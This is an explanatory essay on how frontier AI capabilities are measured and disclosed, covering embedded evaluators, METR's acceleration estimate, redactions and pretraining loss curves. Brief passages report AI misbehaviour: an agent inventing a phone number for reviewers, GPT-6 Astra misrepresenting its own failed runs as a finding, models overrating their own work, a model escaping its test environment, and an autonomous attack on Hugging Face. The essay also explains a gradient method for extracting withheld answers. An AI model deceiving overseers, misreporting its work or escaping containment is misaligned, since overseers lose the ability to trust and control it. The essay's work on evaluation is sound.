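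### The dispute over a CRISPR-like system

How much of the work humans do became a public issue in September 2026, when Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system does.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, objected that the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude (CNN, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, October 2026). He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had told The New York Times that it did not train Claude on users'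 conversations and that its biology team could not read them (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, September 2026).

Biologists can study the enzyme system without knowing how the agents came to find it. If the agents chose where to look and recognised what they had found, the episode is evidence that Claude can carry out a large part of a discovery. If researchers who already suspected the answer pointed the agents towards it, the agents did a fast and thorough search, which is useful but much less surprising. If the Copenhagen data had reached the model, the case would resemble contamination, except that the model would have seen an unpublished finding instead of a test answer.

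Two teams can also find the same thing independently, and the similarity between their findings does not show which explanation is right. The best evidence would be the instructions people gave the agents, the agents' complete logs, and a record of each human intervention. Anthropic holds that evidence, so outsiders can examine the discovery much more easily than the claim that Claude led it.

### Open-world evaluations

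In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue for supplementing benchmarks by giving agents a few long, messy tasks in real settings and reading the logs closely. People may step in when an agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the skill being tested, such as a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots.

They argue that benchmarks can either overstate or understate ability. Developers can train on any task precise enough to grade automatically, which can raise scores more than real ability. But a benchmark with hundreds of tasks cannot spend much on each, whereas Anthropic spent about $20,000 on a single task when it had agents write a C compiler, a program that turns code into a form a computer can run. An agent may also fail a benchmark task for trivial reasons that nobody is there to fix.

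In their first test, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent had to write a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and get the app through review. It succeeded, with one avoidable intervention when it failed to find some login details it had stored. Anyone could verify that the app went on sale, but only the logs showed that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers. They also showed that just $25 of the $1,000 total cost went on development, while nearly all the rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review.

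Kapoor and colleagues describe such tests as a way of finding an agent's upper bound, meaning the best it can do under favourable conditions. In the sense used so far, a success sets only a lower bound on what the agent can do, and it is weak evidence of how a typical attempt would go. The researchers acknowledge that one or two runs cannot rank models, that other teams may be unable to repeat them, and that every intervention makes it harder to separate the agent's work from the human's. They recommend that testers record each intervention, report costs and release the logs. If Anthropic had done this for the enzyme search, much less about it would be in dispute.

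### Marking AI like an employee

Epoch AI has tried an approach between a benchmark and a single long experiment. In a post for the organization, its researcher Anson Ho argued that people should keep checking how well AI handles tasks they do regularly. He first tested AI agents on his own job, and they failed all of his tasks. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) then extended the idea to several kinds of work, including graphic design and planning research projects. Graders used the standards that Epoch applies to its staff, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand the task to AI.

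In October 2026 the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues count that as a failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of this work. The score also doesn't mean that the models are 65% of the way to doing the job, since the points they missed may be the hardest. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. An automatic grader that checked only whether the report had a finding might have given it credit.

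Epoch published results for newer models on November 17 in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, which averaged 65%, even though the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

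These tasks come from one small organisation and were marked by its own standards. Another employer might accept lower-quality work or need different skills. The Remote Labor Index, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, covers a wider range of work. Human judges compare AI's work on freelance projects, such as architecture and animation, with a paid professional's. The center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index began, and that Claude Fable 5 later did so on 15.8%. The newer models also had better scaffolds, so, as in METR's trial, the figures do not separate the model's contribution from that of its tools.

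Human grading is slow, but one reason to keep it for now is that the models Epoch tested ranked their own output above better work by people.

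## Deeper access for testers and limits on what they publish

The answers to many of the open questions about Claude 3.5 Sonnet are in Anthropic's computers and files, or in the memories of its staff. By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were letting a few outside testers look for such answers inside the companies, but both companies could keep confidential material out of the testers' public reports.

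### What each kind of access adds

The table lists the main levels of access beyond an ordinary API key, each with a question about Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it could have helped answer.

| Access | What it adds | Question about Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| A version without refusals | Direct measurement of dangerous skills | How much could it help with hacking or biology? |
| Token probabilities | Signs of answers the model rarely gives | Had it trained on a particular benchmark? |
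| Unedited reasoning | Clues to why an attempt failed | Little to add, since API customers already saw all its output |
| Fine-tuning | A stronger search for hidden skills | Did it lack the skills for the hacking tasks it failed? |
| Weights and internal computations | Systematic attacks and study of the model's workings | How large was it, and did the API serve the model it named? |
| Internal documents and data | Checks on the developer's methods | How close did it come to Anthropic's safety thresholds? |
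| Conversations with staff | Context that nobody wrote down | Why did it score so much higher on Anthropic's private coding test? |

Access to token probabilities can greatly reduce the number of samples a tester needs. Suppose a model gives the correct one-word answer to a dangerous question once in a thousand attempts, on average. A tester who sees only the replies needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once. With token probabilities, the tester can see the answer's 0.001 probability after a single query.

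With the weights, a tester can also search for a revealing prompt without guessing. Let y be an answer that the model normally withholds and x the prompt, in the numerical form that the model works with. The tester calculates

$$L(x) = -\log P(y \mid x),$$

which is small when the model is likely to give that answer. The gradient of L shows how each small change to x would raise or lower it, so the tester can choose a change that makes the answer more likely, and repeat. A black-box tester has to try many changes and see which ones help.

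Casper and colleagues argue against relying only on black-box audits. No one can test every possible input, so the results depend on testers' guesses about which inputs matter. A developer who knows the tests can also fix the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. With white-box access, auditors can run every black-box test as well as stronger ones. Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors should always state what access they had, and that audits meant to provide more scrutiny need more access.

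In 2021, while lobbying on the EU's AI law, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Source code does reveal little about a model whose behaviour depends on its weights, but that is no reason to keep testers from working with the weights.

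Time matters as well. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. A tester can do little fine-tuning in that time even with permission. The paper therefore grades access to the model, information about it and time separately, and proposes three overall levels:

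- AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, for minor updates and low-risk models.
- AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, for models that are significantly more capable than their predecessors.
- AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, for the largest jumps in capability or when the decision to release depends on the tests.

The problem is that the developer will usually have to judge the size of the jump before the outside testers arrive. The October snapshot of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much better at programming than its predecessor, but it kept the same name and might have passed for a minor update.

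Brundage and colleagues' *Frontier AI Auditing*, also from 2026, grades audits by the assurance they provide rather than the access they require. Its four levels run from a time-limited audit to continuous checking that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors.

### Testers inside the companies

Outside testers used to receive a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is not enough because a company may use a model internally long before releasing it, many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model, and a model may detect that it is being tested. Apollo's main example is an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems earlier in 2026 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Apollo argues that tests of a final version could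 not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo was seeking an embedded role for itself at the time, but its argument about timing does not depend on that interest.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promised to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on September 12. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had employee-like access, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Unlike METR, which is there at Anthropic's invitation, bank examiners answer to a regulator with legal powers.

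OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16. It named four assessors: Apollo, METR, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal computations.

| Assessor and host | Scope | What the company can keep out of public reports |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like access for six staff | Confidential details, through narrow redactions; no veto |
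| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months, on whether models could covertly work against their developers without detection | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, and unconfirmed statements by employees |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, on how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
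| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal computations, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers | Confidential information |

Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms for Apollo in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They bar OpenAI from requesting a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain these limits as essential.

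In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce makes a similar promise to report which requests for access OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, and its unredacted report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It will also see an internal-only model, which outsiders know least about. But Transluce's public findings can cover only released models, which outsiders can already test themselves.

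Critics thought OpenAI fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

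OpenAI's four assessments focus on models' behaviour and on safeguards, so they will probably reveal little about the upper limit of its models' capabilities. METR's work at Anthropic has already come closer to showing such a limit.

### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

On November 5, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and by how much. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the work for eleven weeks, from August to October, and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. Anthropic supplied internal data on training, computing power, staffing and the benchmark scores of unreleased models, along with its own forecasts. Lorica notes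 in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR still did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models.

METR's main public measure was Anthropic's capability index, the one that gives the June 2024 snapshot of Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130. METR compared how fast the index had risen in two periods:

$$\text{acceleration} = \frac{\text{points gained per year since October 2025}}{\text{points gained per year from March 2024 to October 2025}}.$$

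| Analysis | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, using private evidence too | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR said the figure in the third row may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. All these estimates concern well-specified tasks, and METR was uncertain how well they reflect ability in messier work.

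METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If Anthropic is progressing twice as fast as before and 80% of the extra speed comes from AI, then without AI it would still be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own.

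Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The withheld material included estimates of progress in training methods, forecasts, and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

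Halfway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR reached a conclusion. METR disclosed two reasons readers might doubt its independence. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

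### The August risk report

METR's private access also let it compare Anthropic's public statements with the evidence behind them. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

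The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it gave readers the wrong idea of how close the company was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

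In an earlier review, METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusion but rejected its argument. Anthropic had claimed in February that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR found that the supporting staff survey was too small and too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's report alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

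### Trusting a conclusion without its evidence

A reader of METR's November assessment has METR's judgement but not most of the evidence for it. Probability theory can help with how much weight to give such a judgement. For the claim that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled,

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{METR reports a doubling} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{METR reports a doubling} \mid \text{false})}.$$

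Suppose a reader starts with even odds that a doubling happened, and thinks METR would report one 80% of the time if it had happened and 20% of the time if it had not. After METR reports a doubling, the odds that it happened become four to one. The numbers are only illustrative, and the redacted evidence might justify far more confidence or less.

Two things suggest that METR would not have reported a doubling lightly. Its finding made Anthropic's August statement look too modest, so the company's power to redact did not prevent an unwelcome conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026) also says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations shaped the finding.

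METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Another team might have read it differently. Brinsa reports that most of the METR staff on the project thought a doubling was likely.

The redactions weaken some of METR's claims more than others. Outsiders can partly check the acceleration because METR published the estimates from the capability index. They have much less evidence for checking the claims that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration and that no clear bottleneck prevents further acceleration. Those two claims matter most for predicting the next year, but they warrant less confidence.

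Outsiders can infer some things from public figures. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) inferred from this one number that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. His inference assumes that a line of code is as valuable as it was before 2025, and some of his colleagues disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion. Models also may not improve as fast as researchers' output grows, because experiments still need computing power.

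Some redactions do less damage. After the 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 by METR, METR's Lucas Sato explained that OpenAI had removed some long extracts of reasoning and other details, and that the removals did not affect METR's conclusions. Readers would not have known this if METR had not been free to tell them.

### Models the public cannot use

Outsiders can study the records that thousands of people made of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before it was retired, but hardly any exist for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic considered that model too dangerous for general release, as Kai Williams explained in an article reprinted in Fred Talks (2026). Williams also describes how an early snapshot of the model emailed the Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman to report that it had escaped from its test environment.

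The public could not rerun benchmarks on Mythos Preview or try their own prompts. This is partly why the AI Security Institute's tests are valuable, but they cover only hacking. For most of the model's other abilities, readers had to rely on Anthropic and the organisations it chose to give access.

Even most of those organisations could not check some claims about the model. Mythos Preview was a large jump over earlier models, and outsiders wanted to know whether AI had helped to produce it. Anthropic said that the gains it could identify came from human research. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company as saying that its most direct evidence, interviews with the people involved, was also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details were sensitive. Testing the finished model could not settle the question, because a model built with AI's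 help might behave exactly like one built without it.

Holding models back also distorts estimates of progress. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and no other change in the pace of progress. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on including internal models, which only Anthropic and its chosen testers can measure. From the public models, outsiders can infer only that Anthropic's best model is at least as capable as the best one it has released.

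METR's first Frontier Risk Report briefly reduced this problem in early 2026. Four companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google) gave METR's staff access to internal models and to the reasoning those models wrote, according to backlist's summary, *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. Each company received a private report and then approved which non-public evidence METR could publish. Testers don't have to negotiate such terms for open-weight models. In METR's list of its model evaluations, the only ones done without the developer's involvement are of models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which both publish weights.

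### The case for secrecy and the replies

Developers worry that deeper access could help people misuse a model. A dishonest tester could use a version without refusals to plan a cyberattack, and someone who can experiment with the safety filters may learn how to get past them. These risks are a strong reason to choose testers carefully and keep dangerous answers private, but a weaker reason to withhold a summary of how a model scored against a safety threshold, as Anthropic did in 2024.

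Theft is also a risk, because every organisation with access is another target. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key to public models, and in the other they systematically probed its public systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Testers do not need a copy of the weights, because a developer can give them what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, which lets them run almost any analysis through an interface without being able to take the weights away. Charnock and colleagues suggest adding safeguards that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, records of everything a visitor opens, and document rooms on the company's premises. More ambitious methods would use cryptography to let testers examine private data without seeing it, but these are still too slow for large models.

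Rivals could also learn from what testers see. Token probabilities can reveal parts of a model's design, including clues to its size, which is one reason a developer might withhold them from researchers who want them. Testers who work for several companies may unintentionally carry ideas from one to another, and METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Confidentiality agreements and waiting periods between assignments reduce this risk but cannot eliminate it, because testers still remember what they have seen.

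Anthropic's stated reason for its November redactions, that the evidence could speed up other developers, is the hardest for outsiders to judge. Details of a real advance in training would help competitors and might accelerate a race that many people already consider too fast. But a company would want to hide the same details for purely commercial reasons, and outsiders can't tell from the redacted page which reason applies. One solution is to show the full evidence to somebody with public authority. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic. Another solution is to end the secrecy after some time, since Anthropic's rivals could learn little today from details such as the size of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

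Companies' terms of service often forbid attempts to break a model's safeguards, so a researcher who tests them without an agreement may lose access or face legal action. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a 2024 paper by Longpre and colleagues, proposed that developers promise not to punish good-faith safety research. Such a promise would require far less from a company than embedding testers, and it would protect researchers the company had not selected.

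### What developers have to disclose

Companies have become less open by at least one measure. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a research project based at Stanford University, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. The average score was 40 in the 2025 edition, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. New questions and newly included companies may explain part of the fall, and the index doesn't measure whether the disclosures are true. Developers revealed least about training data, training compute and how people use their models, which are also gaps in the record of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

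Governments have begun to require some disclosure. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic and OpenAI have signed, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI law. Signatories must send regulators a report on the risks of their most capable models, though much of it need not be made public. The code also calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, does not specify what this means in practice. They designed their three levels partly to define it.

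California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks and state how far outside evaluators were involved, though the law doesn't require them to use any. Developers may redact material to protect trade secrets and security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, so it probably used fewer.

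An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the framework works like licensing in practice. Also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). The public therefore cannot tell which tests the government runs on a new model, or what result would lead it to object to a release.

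## Disputes about capability ceilings

A capability ceiling is a claimed limit on what a model, a training method or further scaling can achieve. While Claude 3.5 Sonnet was available, many people argued that AI had reached such a limit. Most of them could not see the training results needed to test the claim. OpenAI and Anthropic published some of those results two years later.

### A model, a method or scale

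Somebody who wrote in 2024 that language models could not do competition mathematics might have meant any of the claims in this table.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Who could get that evidence for Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| This model cannot do the task | Failure despite good prompts, tools, many attempts and preferably fine-tuning | Outsiders, except for the fine-tuning |
| This kind of training cannot produce the ability | Training runs that differ only in the disputed method | Anthropic |
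| More scale would bring little further gain | Loss and test scores for models of different sizes, set against the compute each one took | Anthropic |

Failing a test does not establish an upper limit on what a model can do, so it is even weaker evidence against the training method as a whole.

Claims about scale usually concern pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers measure progress there by the loss, the model's average surprise per token on text it has not seen:

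$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

Perplexity, $e^{L}$, expresses the same thing differently. At a perplexity of 8, the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found that loss fell smoothly as training compute C grew, roughly as

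$$L \propto C^{-0.05}.$$

Each tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by about 11%, so diminishing returns were part of the pattern from the beginning. To show that scaling has stopped working, someone would need evidence that loss is falling more slowly than this pattern predicts, or that abilities no longer improve when loss falls.

A model's abilities are harder to predict than its loss, a problem that Schaeffer and Koyejo (2024) studied. A multiple-choice score, for instance, depends on how much probability the model gives to each wrong option as well as to the right one, and those probabilities are hard to infer from the average loss.

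### The slowdown argument of late 2024

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg followed with *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI*. According to its unnamed sources, Claude 3.5 Opus did better than its predecessor in Anthropic's tests, but by less than the company had expected given the model's size and cost. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off.

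Sutskever's statement was about pretraining, but many readers took the reports to mean that AI as a whole was slowing. Caputo (2025) distinguished between them in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, describing growing evidence that pretraining might be "hitting a wall" and noting that companies were turning to models that reason before they answer. He also warned that governments were writing laws on the assumption that AI would advance through bigger pretraining runs.

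Anthropic announced in June 2024 that it would release Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Opus later that year, but it never released Opus. In December, the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis claimed in *Scaling Laws* that Anthropic had finished training Opus and that the model had performed as well as its scale predicted. According to SemiAnalysis, Anthropic kept Opus in-house and used it to write training data for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to score Sonnet's answers during training, and Sonnet improved a lot without becoming much more expensive to run.

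The Bloomberg and SemiAnalysis accounts are partly compatible, because a model can improve exactly as the scaling curve predicts and still not be worth selling. Claude 3 Opus had cost customers five times as much per token as Sonnet, and a successor with a modest lead might not have justified that price.

In January 2025, Amodei denied that a larger or more expensive model was involved, which directly contradicts SemiAnalysis. His denial deserves more weight than an account from unnamed sources because he was in a position to know and put his name to it. But the denial is less clear about the October snapshot, because the training dates he gave fit the June one. A larger model that Anthropic finished later in 2024 could have helped only with the October upgrade, which was also called Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

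An unsupported figure for the model's size also circulated. Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2024), from Microsoft and the University of Washington, tested several models in *MEDEC*, a study of whether AI can find errors in clinical notes. They listed the October snapshot at about 175 billion parameters (weights). They described most of their figures for closed models as estimates and gave no method for this one. News sites repeated the number, which looked like inside information because of Microsoft's name. It could be right, and it is consistent with Amodei's description of the model as "mid-sized", but so are many other numbers.

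| Claim in late 2024 and early 2025 | Could outsiders test it at the time? | What came out later |
|---|---|---|
| Orion improved less than OpenAI had hoped | Not before its release | OpenAI released it in February 2025 as GPT-4.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Opus disappointed Anthropic, or worked but cost too much | No | Anthropic never released it |
| A larger model helped to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | Amodei denied it |
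| Claude 3.5 Sonnet had about 175 billion parameters | No | Anthropic has published no figure |
| AI progress was slowing | Partly, from the scores of released models | Scores rose faster than before |

The last claim was the broadest and the easiest for outsiders to check. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's capability index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, and dates the change to April 2024. The index was therefore already rising faster when the articles about a slowdown appeared seven months later, though few people could have recognised the new trend so soon.

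### What OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), he proposed that developers use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety limits. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who had led the 2020 work on scaling laws, replied on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he published Anthropic's loss curve and argued that loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

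*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, listed the figures from both companies, along with scores on Anthropic's capability index. Each company measured loss on its own data and in its own units, so readers can compare losses only within a company.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June snapshot | 0.279 | 130 |
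| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October snapshot | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's best internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones, which probably favours Claude. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 177.4 in this set but about 169 in Anthropic's earlier summary, so scores from different publications of the index are not directly comparable.

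The three Sonnet models have the same loss to three decimal places. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic built them on the same pretrained model, or on very similar ones, and that the October gains came from later training. This fits Amodei's denial, but it also fits SemiAnalysis's account, in which Anthropic used the larger model to produce material for that later training.

OpenAI's figures largely vindicate 2024 claims that pretraining had slowed. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for METR that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that the measure hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He concluded that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 had come almost entirely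 from training after pretraining and the move to reasoning models.

The same figures count against a general slowdown, since the index rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 while the loss barely moved. The figures also give little support to the idea that scale had stopped working. GPT-4.5, the model behind the Orion reports, had a clearly lower loss than GPT-4o and scored ten points higher on the index. Its problem was that o1 scored even higher despite having a higher loss. OpenAI's flat loss curve between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 may mostly reflect a choice to sell cheaper models instead of larger ones.

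According to Cotra and Denain, the slow period ended in early 2026, and the logarithm of perplexity has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast as before. However, OpenAI measured loss on a fixed set of text from its own code and admits that the set is small. Mowshowitz mentions a worry that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the bend in the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz himself doubts this.

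Pachocki argues that perplexity captures broad ability in one number, does not reach a maximum as ordinary benchmarks do, and is available before the riskier stages of training begin. He also conceded four problems, which *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists as the difficulty of comparing companies, the weak link to practical tests, the omission of progress outside pretraining, and the unknown floor. The floor matters for any claim about a ceiling because some text is unpredictable however good the model is, and nobody knows how much of the remaining loss comes from such text.

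Kaplan mainly objected that a limit based on loss ignores later training. Such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes him as concluding that loss tends to give a lower bound on capabilities "but not an upper bound". Kaplan also argued that a company could make its loss look worse at almost no cost, because customers don't pay for low loss. Larsen and colleagues gave the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which could be extremely capable even though its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite. They still thought a limit on perplexity would be better than none, as long as a competent third party checked for tricks.

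Kaplan's last objection was that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which he considers less safe. In Anthropic's automated audits of four models that went through later training together, misbehaviour scores fell with model size, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He called this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise a test.

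On the same day, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 had each used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, many of them far fewer, and that outsiders tended to overestimate the amount. Outsiders who judge the returns to scale by plotting public test scores against estimated compute will be misled if their estimates are several times too high, and more so if the error differs between companies.

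### "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known claim about a ceiling from 2025 concerned reasoning models. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), at Apple, tested several of them in *The Illusion of Thinking*, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. They used puzzles because they could increase the difficulty gradually and have a program check every move. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of N disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes

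$$2^N - 1$$

moves, which is 127 for seven disks and 1,023 for ten.

On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models. On moderately hard ones, reasoning helped. Beyond a certain size, both kinds failed completely. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began writing less reasoning, although they were well below their token limit. Putting the solution method in the prompt made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues took this as evidence of a basic limit in how such models reason.

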